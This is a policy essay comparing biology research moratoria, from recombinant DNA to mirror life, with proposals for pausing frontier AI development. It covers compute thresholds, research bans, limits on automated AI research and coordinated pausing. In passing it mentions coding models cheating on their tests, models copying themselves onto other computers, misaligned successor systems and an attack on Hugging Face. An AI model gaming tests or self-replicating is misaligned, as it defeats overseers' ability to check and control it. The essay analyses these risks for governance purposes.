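In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a laboratory might accidentally make a bacterium that caused cancer or that antibiotics could not kill. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought a small group together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July Science published their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". According to Time's *Doomsday*, the two types were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

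The group could not enforce any of this, and many scientists protested. Even so, researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to its risk. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, met right after the conference and recommended that the agency adopt these conclusions as guidelines.

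The guidelines that followed have lasted about fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing them with a policy that would extend oversight to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

Researchers gave up little by complying with the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Stanford University was already seeking a patent, but Genentech, which made the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976. Researchers also knew that a conference was coming, so they were pausing a short list of experiments for months rather than giving up a career.

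### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that could pass between ferrets. On January 20, 2012, after an outcry, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments.

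The halt was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, reports that it ended on January 23, 2013, with a letter from 40 scientists who had signed up to it. They supported resuming the work in countries that had dealt with the biosafety questions, which the United States had not yet done. The US government released new rules for this kind of research the following month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

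No signatory is known to have broken the halt, but it covered only new experiments. The two teams' results came out in June 2012, while the halt was still in force, although many people had wanted to keep them secret, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. Anyone could then read that about nine mutations separated an ordinary bird flu virus from one that spread among ferrets.

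The scientists whose work was stopped by the moratorium on H5N1 research decided themselves that it could end, and they didn't have to convince anyone outside the group. Fouchier said that all 40 believed the benefits outweighed the risks, but admitted that weighing the two "is not an exact science". MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that an editorial in Nature disagreed that the matter was closed.

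### Gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2026

The US government imposed the next halt on October 17, 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories prompted it to reconsider the risks (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). It stopped new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also encouraged researchers with private money or existing grants to stop voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

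The funding pause was to end once the government adopted a new policy after a public review. Officials hoped to finish the review in less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such projects, according to the agency's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that 21 studies had lost funding in 2014 and that some were still on hold when the pause ended.

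A funder can enforce a rule like this by withholding money, but somebody still has to decide which projects it covers. In 2016, NIH staff flagged a proposal to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses, in work connected with Wuhan, and a committee at the agency let it proceed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* treats this as a failure of the rule, but that is still disputed. The answer depends on what anyone could reasonably have expected the hybrid viruses to do, and the experiments were meant partly to find out what they would do.

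The rules kept changing after 2017. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, though narrower than an earlier proposal, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

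The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for a second moratorium. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials completed a new policy, due within 120 days. On June 18, NIH told universities to review all their projects by June 30 (Elliott, 2025). The White House missed the 120-day deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order.

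The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2025 suspension with a ban that has no end date. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board reviews borderline projects. The suspension stays in force until agencies have put the new policy into effect, which CIDRAP expected in mid-November (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If that reading is correct, the government has ruled out funding work that 40 flu researchers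 said in 2013 was worth the risk.

The prohibition has two gaps that matter for the comparison with AI. It does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, and according to the policy itself, stopping them would require a new statute. It also does not cover purely computational research unless certain foreign institutions or people are involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology without banning it.

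Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy's categories are so broad that it will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The 2014 rule covered only three kinds of virus, while the 2026 rule covers any biological agent and leaves much more to judgement.

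### Heritable genome editing

A child born from an embryo with edited DNA can pass the change on. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers called it irresponsible to create such children before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese health rules had forbidden it since 2003. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth in China of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans but not made them public. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

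The formal call for a moratorium came only in March 2019, after the breach. Writing in Nature, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, asked governments to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, judged the use justified and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory work on embryos that nobody would implant could continue during the moratorium. In 2020 a commission of national science academies added the technical condition that no edited embryo be used to start a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise edits without causing unwanted changes.

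Governments never set up the joint framework that the 18 had in mind, and the five years they proposed would have ended in 2024. National laws restrain the practice instead, and around 70 countries prohibit it. In the United States, Congress has used the annual budget since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications. In May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a further ten-year moratorium. In the same year, though, investors put about 30 million dollars into Preventive, an American company that wants to make embryo editing safe enough to use. The restraint has mostly held, with one notorious exception, but in its second decade it faces commercial pressure that did not exist at the start.

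### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Dozens of scientists warned in Science in December 2024 that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise such an organism, which could then spread unchecked among people, animals and plants. IFLScience reports that they wrote that some researchers "had begun work toward creating lifeforms" of this kind, but thought success was probably more than a decade away.

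Some of those researchers themselves called for a halt. Two scientists who had spent much of their careers trying to build synthetic cells wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that research to develop mirror life should not continue without compelling evidence that the risks were acceptable. Nautilus reports that teams that had considered making mirror bacteria gave up the idea.

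No worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms exists. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended one, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity specialist, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulating the key technologies later. The July 2026 US policy goes further for federally funded work, with a footnote that bars the use of federal money to help create mirror organisms.

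It is harder to decide how early to stop. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and chemists can produce them without any mirror organism. But the WHO (2026) regards mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key steps towards mirror life. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. Some also question how large the danger is. In an article by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), Dr Perrin complained that the warning had paid too little attention to possible immune responses and existing drugs.

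Nobody has defied the scientists' call in the two years since they made it, but nobody is yet able to, so it has not been tested on anyone close to succeeding.

### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Gain-of-function research, including H5N1 | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life | More capable AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule define it sharply? | Yes, as two types of experiment | No; it depends on expected results | Yes, as a pregnancy from an edited embryo | Yes for the organism, less so for the steps before it | Training size is measurable but a rough guide to danger |
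| Who can do it? | A small number of laboratories | Specialist virus laboratories | Many teams with fertility and gene-editing skills | Nobody yet | A few companies at the frontier; more as costs fall |
| How much money depends on it? | Almost none | Research grants, mostly | Little, but investors have arrived | Almost none | The main business of several very large companies |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Rarely before publication | Rarely before publication | Rarely before a birth | With difficulty | Large training runs, often; new algorithms, hardly |
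| Are there substitutes? | Other experiments, for a few months | Some safer methods, though virologists dispute how good they are | Embryo screening, for most couples | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Existing models and specialised tools, for many uses |
| Does the research speed itself up? | Slightly, as a better tool | No | No | No | Yes |

The precedents support the 2023 letter in one respect, since scientists have stopped promising work because colleagues asked them to, without inspectors or penalties. But gain-of-function research was an odd example, because by March 2023 the US government had been willing to fund it again for more than five years. The cases are also much better evidence about whether scientists will comply with a halt than about whether halts improve safety, because none of the five is known to have prevented a disaster. Decades of work with recombinant DNA have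 not produced the epidemics that people feared in 1974.

Money seems to matter most for compliance. The voluntary halts in biology held best where researchers lost some time but very little income. An AI company that stops improving its models risks losing customers to one that does not, and its investors have already paid for the next model. Companies can still manage a short delay. Anthropic's postponement of a training run from November to January is about as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium, or shorter. The biological cases give no reason to expect competing companies to keep up a voluntary halt for years.

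Who pays for the research matters almost as much. When scientists would not restrain themselves, or disagreed about whether they should, the US government could stop funding their work. Cutting funding works on university virologists, but it would do little to a company that finances its own data centres. The 2026 policy leaves a gap for private laboratories, and the same gap in an AI moratorium would exempt nearly all frontier AI development. Such a moratorium would therefore need a statute, or some control over the chips, from the start.

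Biology's lessons apply most clearly to AI in the number of people a rule has to reach. He Jiankui broke the norm on genome editing with a small team and widely available tools. Nobody can train a frontier model that way at present, because it takes large data centres that only a few companies can afford. The firms that make DNA to order give biology a similar point of control. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls them the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Ram complains that a new US standard will require them to flag sequences by what they do, but the promised guidance on how to do so has not appeared. An AI rule could count chips instead, which is much easier. This advantage will shrink as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

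Defining what to ban is a more serious problem, and the closest parallel is gain-of-function research. Regulators had to judge experiments by results that nobody had seen yet, and after twelve years they still have not found wording that satisfies both sides. A developer starting a training run does not know exactly what the model will be able to do either. A rule is easier to apply when it covers a visible event, as in genome editing, where everyone can agree on whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo. The nearest equivalent for AI is a training run above a certain size, but a rule based on size misses dangers from smaller runs or better algorithms.

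AI developers also lack a way to continue their research safely, which the biologists at Asilomar had. Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories gave the biologists reason to believe that an accident would stay small, so they could restart after seven months. A conference is unlikely to end an AI moratorium as quickly until developers can contain their systems well enough to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

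AI research speeds itself up, which has no real counterpart in biology. A laboratory that breaks an AI moratorium gets a system that helps it build the next one, whereas a virologist who had secretly broken the H5N1 halt would have had a paper ready a year early. Suppose, with invented figures, that research becomes 50% faster after every six months of work. A laboratory that cheats for eighteen months then gains 6 + 9 + 13.5 = 28.5 months of progress at the original speed, while its rivals make none. The longer the moratorium, the greater the reward for cheating and the more damage a single cheat can do. An AI moratorium meant to last for years therefore needs far better verification than any of the biological ones had, closer to what countries expect of arms control.

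Mirror life may be the most useful precedent for a conditional moratorium on superintelligence, since nobody has built either and no customer depends on either. Biologists warned against mirror life while it was still years away and most of its benefits were available by other means. AI companies could likewise agree to stop short of superintelligence before any of them can build it. They would be giving up more than the biologists, though, because each step towards superintelligence is a product they can sell, while the steps towards mirror life bring in almost no money.

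## Deciding which research is covered

Drafters can define the research a moratorium covers by the compute a training run uses, by the subject of the research, by whether AI systems do the work, or by the field in which people will use the result. Each of these criteria misses some work that could lead to a misaligned successor, so ambitious proposals use more than one.

The most detailed proposal is the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025. It limits training based on how much compute is used and other research based on its subject, and it exempts AI for particular applications. The agreement assumes that the United States and China both want to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses.

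### Compute thresholds

The usual measure of compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought of. Counting operations is easier, and a regulator can act on the count before the model exists.

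The MIRI draft has these thresholds:

| Operations in the run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance disclosure of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | No such training |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the agreement | No such training |

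Hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lowest threshold, 10^22 operations, by accident, because that takes about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban at 10^24 is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, so the MIRI team chose a number it considered safely low. The Sanders bill's threshold is ten times higher.

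A threshold on training compute misses capability that developers can add with less of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Developers can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which takes no further training. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). They can also fine-tune an existing model, usually with less than 1 percent of the original training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives an early example of distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of the compute.

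MIRI's lower threshold for older models closes only part of this gap. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^25 operations to train usually takes less than 10^23, so the draft would not forbid it, though any run above 10^22 would still need the inspectors' approval.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes extra computing at the time of use as the main way frontier systems gain capability today. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that the problem may be limited. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a great many chips, people could run it that way only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be monitoring under MIRI's plan.

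### How falling compute needs wear a threshold down

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, because they find better algorithms and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years a training run at a threshold of *T* operations can reach a capability that would take *T* × *g*^*t* operations today. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated *g* at about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

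Suppose that regulators fix MIRI's threshold at 10^24 because they fear a capability that takes 10^25 operations today. The capability slips under the threshold once the requirement has fallen tenfold, after log 10 / log *g* years:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the capability fits under 10^24 | What a run of 10^24 achieves after two years, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
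| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^26 |
| 50 times | 7 months | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The threefold row is close to the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on the falling price of running models, not on training. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* derives a figure slightly above Epoch AI's upper bound.

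Small clusters also become a problem. The draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. Such a cluster can perform 10^22 operations in a week, so it would need about two years to train a capability that takes 10^24 today. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the same training would take about ten weeks starting a year from now, and one week starting in two years. Scher and colleagues foresee that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they would not want governments to monitor those even if it were possible.

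These calculations probably overstate how fast a threshold would wear down during a moratorium. Epoch AI's estimate comes from years when training runs were growing quickly, and some algorithms help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, including the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If regulators stopped training runs from growing, they would also stop much of this gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports a slower estimate, reporting that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances.

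But the 2025 paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while its estimates reach 10^23. According to Epoch AI's February essay, models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A compute threshold may therefore slow the progress that would make it outdated, but there is no good evidence that a fixed threshold would stay effective for many years.

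Regulators can lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel do so regularly, guided by broad capability tests. The threshold would fall whenever a new model matched the previous best with less compute. They cite EU law, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. But each reduction brings more harmless training under the rule, so regulators cannot lower the threshold indefinitely.

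A limit on compute also does not restrict other sources of progress. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a fiftyfold annual increase in compute, and freezing the size of training runs would still leave the tenfold gain from efficiency. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise concludes that even a cap below the level in common use would not pause development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

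### Banning a subject of research

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training mainly because research could make limits on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that steady gains in efficiency would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. A single discovery can also bring several years' gains at once, with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also make an entirely different approach to AI work with so few chips that no compute threshold would cover it.

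The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train it;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to evade the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. The draft permits and encourages AI research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The technical body could also grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles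 and medical technology, even if they exceed 10^24 operations.

Unlike a compute threshold, a ban on better methods can stop a small experiment with large consequences, but such experiments are hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers need larger, more visible tests to find the good ones. These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's, because most innovations may need little computing power to develop while the few most valuable ones need a lot.

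The ban also has to define a "significant" gain in capability or a "dramatic" saving in compute. The MIRI draft leaves this to the technical body, and Scher's later work deliberately leaves the boundary open. Regulators of gain-of-function research have the same difficulty.

### Why safety and capability research overlap

An exemption for safety research is hard to write because making a model do what people want is both a safety aim and a commercial one. A model that follows instructions faithfully is less likely to pursue goals of its own, and it also completes more of the work that people give it. Researchers who stop a coding model from cheating on its tests remove a form of misalignment and make the model a better programmer. Anthropic's trial in which weak models supervised stronger ones served both aims too. People will need such methods to supervise systems more capable than themselves,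 but a method that succeeds also gets better work from the stronger model.

Researchers also cannot control how others use what they learn. A team studying how a network works might discover that large parts of it do nothing useful, and another team could use the finding to train a cheaper model. Safety researchers can use a test of a dangerous skill to judge when to worry, but developers can also use it to make their models score higher. Reviewing plans in advance is of limited help because, as Scher notes, the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

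A drafter could exempt research based on its purpose, but any company can describe its research as safety work, often with some truth. Judging research by its main effect is fairer to researchers but requires predicting that effect. The strictest rule would ban any research that raises general capability at all, including much of alignment research. In Gan's model, a one-year moratorium lowers the risk far less when safety research achieves less, so a ban this broad could defeat its own purpose.

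The MIRI draft covers research based on its effect, and only if the gain in capability is significant. It has no general exemption for alignment research, though the technical body may choose to exempt safety evaluations. Work that combines alignment and capability research seems to fit best in the draft's "controlled" category, because researchers could continue while reviewers monitored the effect on capability. Some proposals would control publication instead of the research itself.

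### Academic freedom, free speech and secrecy

A compute threshold set near the frontier affects a few companies, whereas a ban on a subject affects every university that teaches it. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Under the draft, academics could be barred from pursuing and teaching a line of research because of what a company might build with it. Scher warns that governments could misuse the means of enforcement for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could harm research that the rules allow. The MIRI team responds that superintelligence cannot be prevented otherwise, and hopes that a narrow rule would do negligible damage outside AI.

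In the United States, researchers could also challenge a ban in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how licensing rules for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research could face challenges under the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. MIRI presented the analysis as a starting point.

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. The government also used its arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996.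 These cases show that a democracy can restrict research for decades, but they do not settle whether a ban on AI research would survive in court. A limit on training is probably easier to defend, since it restricts how a company uses its chips, not what a researcher may write.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outsiders cannot check a company's claims about a model if the law keeps the methods behind it secret, and university researchers would know less about the systems they are trying to make safe. The secrets would also be hard to keep. Scher points out that an important algorithm may be a small piece of knowledge, and that computer scientists often work in public code repositories.

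One argument for covering research on cheaper training methods is that nobody can withdraw a method after publication, and people who intend to break the moratorium can read it too. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This argument is strong for a method that would let a small cluster train a dangerous system, but much weaker for an ordinary paper that cuts training costs by a few percent. A ban that treated both alike would block a great deal of open science for little gain in safety.

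### Limiting AI systems that do AI research

A rule can also limit what AI systems do in research without restricting human researchers. Amodei's waiting period is a temporary limit of this kind. Such a limit guards against models passing on their faults and against research moving faster than people can check it, but people could still train a much larger, misaligned model themselves.

It is hard to say when an AI system is doing the research, because an engineer may ask it to complete a line of code, write a whole program or run an experiment overnight, with no natural boundary between these tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex codebase merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Epoch AI reads this as a sign of help from AI, but the figures do not show who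 made the decisions. A rule could require a person to approve every change, but that approval may become a formality as the volume of code grows.

Scher considers limiting the models themselves. An agreement might cap code at 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would avoid judging each use but would probably make new models worse at ordinary programming. Testers also cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score might only mean that they had not found the right way to prompt it.

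Even so, some rule of this kind is becoming necessary. Advancing AI has so far required both compute and scarce experts, and a government can keep track of a few thousand experts. Once AI systems can do the research, compute alone will be enough, and Barnett warns that limits on human researchers will then be much less effective. The only legal advantage Scher sees is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people.

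### A single field of use

The narrowest rule bans AI research aimed at one dangerous use, such as designing pathogens. Governments already regulate work with pathogens, so they have definitions and experts to draw on, and most AI companies would lose nothing. Such a ban can be worthwhile in itself, but it does little about misaligned successors, because developers can keep making general systems more capable. A general model may also learn the banned skill from ordinary biology texts, even if no one intended it to.

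The field of use is more helpful as the basis for an exemption. MIRI's exemption for specific applications would spare tools such as AlphaFold, but its wording is loose. The draft lists "scientific discovery" as a specific application, which could describe either a program that predicts protein shapes or an automated scientist that can study anything, including AI. Text prediction could likewise be called a single task, even though text covers nearly everything people know.

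A better test might be whether the system, or the method behind it, would still work well in another field without changes. A network useful only for proteins would be exempt, but a new training method first demonstrated on proteins would not. The exemption concerns only the path to superintelligence, so a government that fears engineered diseases still needs a separate rule for protein models that can design them.

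### Six projects under each rule

The table applies a version of each rule to six projects. The compute threshold is 10^24 operations. The subject ban covers significantly better methods of training general-purpose models. The automation limit bars AI systems from doing capability research unless a person directs each step, and the field ban covers pathogen design.

| Project | Compute threshold | Subject ban | Automation limit | Field ban |
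|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Stops it | Allows it if the methods are already known | Allows it if people direct it | Allows it |
| A university paper on cheaper training | Allows it if the experiments are small | Stops it if the saving is large | Allows it if people did the research | Allows it |
| A method that makes models more obedient and more capable | Allows it below the threshold | Depends on the size of the gain in capability | Allows it if people did the research | Allows it |
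| An interpretability finding that speeds training | Allows it below the threshold | Allows the study, but may stop use of the finding | Allows it if people did the research | Allows it |
| A protein model | Allows it below the threshold | Allows it if the method is useful only for proteins | Allows it | Stops it if it designs pathogens |
| Agents that write a laboratory's training code | Allows it until the laboratory starts a large run | Stops it if the code contains better methods | Stops it | Allows it |

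The very large run shows why MIRI combines a subject ban with a compute threshold, since the ban alone wouldn't cover a company that simply scales up a known method. The ban covers work like the university paper, which an academic can do with too few chips to reach the threshold. MIRI's draft would encourage the protein model, or at most require approval for a run above 10^22 operations, but it may be the only one of the six that a ban on pathogen design could stop.

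Whether a moratorium should cover a method that makes models both more obedient and more capable depends on how much it improves each. If the method made models much better at following instructions and slightly better at everything else, a reviewer could reasonably let it continue as controlled research. If most of the gain were in general capability, describing the work as alignment research should not exempt it from the moratorium.

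The interpretability finding is a harder case because nobody could have classified it when the study began. The MIRI draft would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. That is more sensible than punishing the researchers, which would give them a reason to hide the finding or avoid interpretability altogether.

AI agents have made the MIRI draft's treatment of existing models its most outdated part. The draft mainly restricts training and lets companies keep running existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's merged code. The ban on research subjects would still cover any better training method that an agent invented, but inspectors would have to find it among large amounts of routine code. Anyone adapting the draft today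 should add an explicit limit on automated AI research.

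## Setting the threshold that starts the moratorium

A moratorium can start as soon as its rule takes effect, as the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed, or when AI systems reach a level of danger that regulators set in advance. The second option requires a measurable trigger. If the trigger is too high, the moratorium starts after the dangerous system exists.

### Starting now or waiting

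The main argument for starting a moratorium later is that safety researchers learn more from stronger models. If a moratorium had begun in March 2023, they would have studied GPT-4 during it, and Amodei thinks models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much about deception from them. Researchers who start later have models that can show the behaviour people fear and can do part of the safety work.

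A later moratorium may also last longer. Evidence of danger gets clearer as models improve, so a government that would barely have tolerated a six-month moratorium in 2023 might accept one of several years after an alarming test result. Before it starts, people learn how criminals misuse the models and which safeguards work.

A conditional moratorium is easier to pass than an unconditional one. Most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and disagree only about which systems those are. The moratorium could start, for example, when a model can complete 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers, with 80 percent reliability. A company whose models cannot do this could agree to the rule without stopping any of its current work.

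An immediate moratorium is simpler to explain and harder to game than a conditional one, and nobody can miss the moment to start it. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published a week after the July 2026 employees' letter, describes two ways a government that waits could miss that moment. The government might change its mind, or models might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have passed the first. Supporters of waiting reply that regulators can set the trigger low enough to make missing the moment very unlikely. Regulators can do that, but a lower trigger gives up some of the benefit of waiting, and existing models may already meet one low enough to be safe.

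The case for waiting is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers now have much stronger models, and the Hugging Face attack gave the public a real incident to judge by. Gan also found that waiting longer helps noticeably only under particular assumptions.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked out how a trigger could stop several companies at once. Their scheme has five steps:

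1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
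4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably under an outsider's supervision.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that stopped them.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the stop | Who decides when it ends |
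|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Published results | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator, through fines | The regulator |

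Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require such stops, but they consider the shared auditor the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. American and European antitrust rules forbid competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to stop development could look like such an agreement. An auditor makes it easier to comply with these rules, because if each company has its own contract with the auditor, the companies need not discuss their plans with one another. However, a company could still break its contract and pay the penalty.

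A leading company might also report a false alarm to delay its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might want a stop to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and whistleblower protections, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams.

The proposal leaves open the hardest question, which is how badly a model has to fail to start the moratorium. The threshold should be high, because stopping several companies is drastic, but a high threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass. The proposal also does not define a "similar" model, so a rival could avoid step three by pointing to some difference in design or training data.

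### What became of the companies' own triggers

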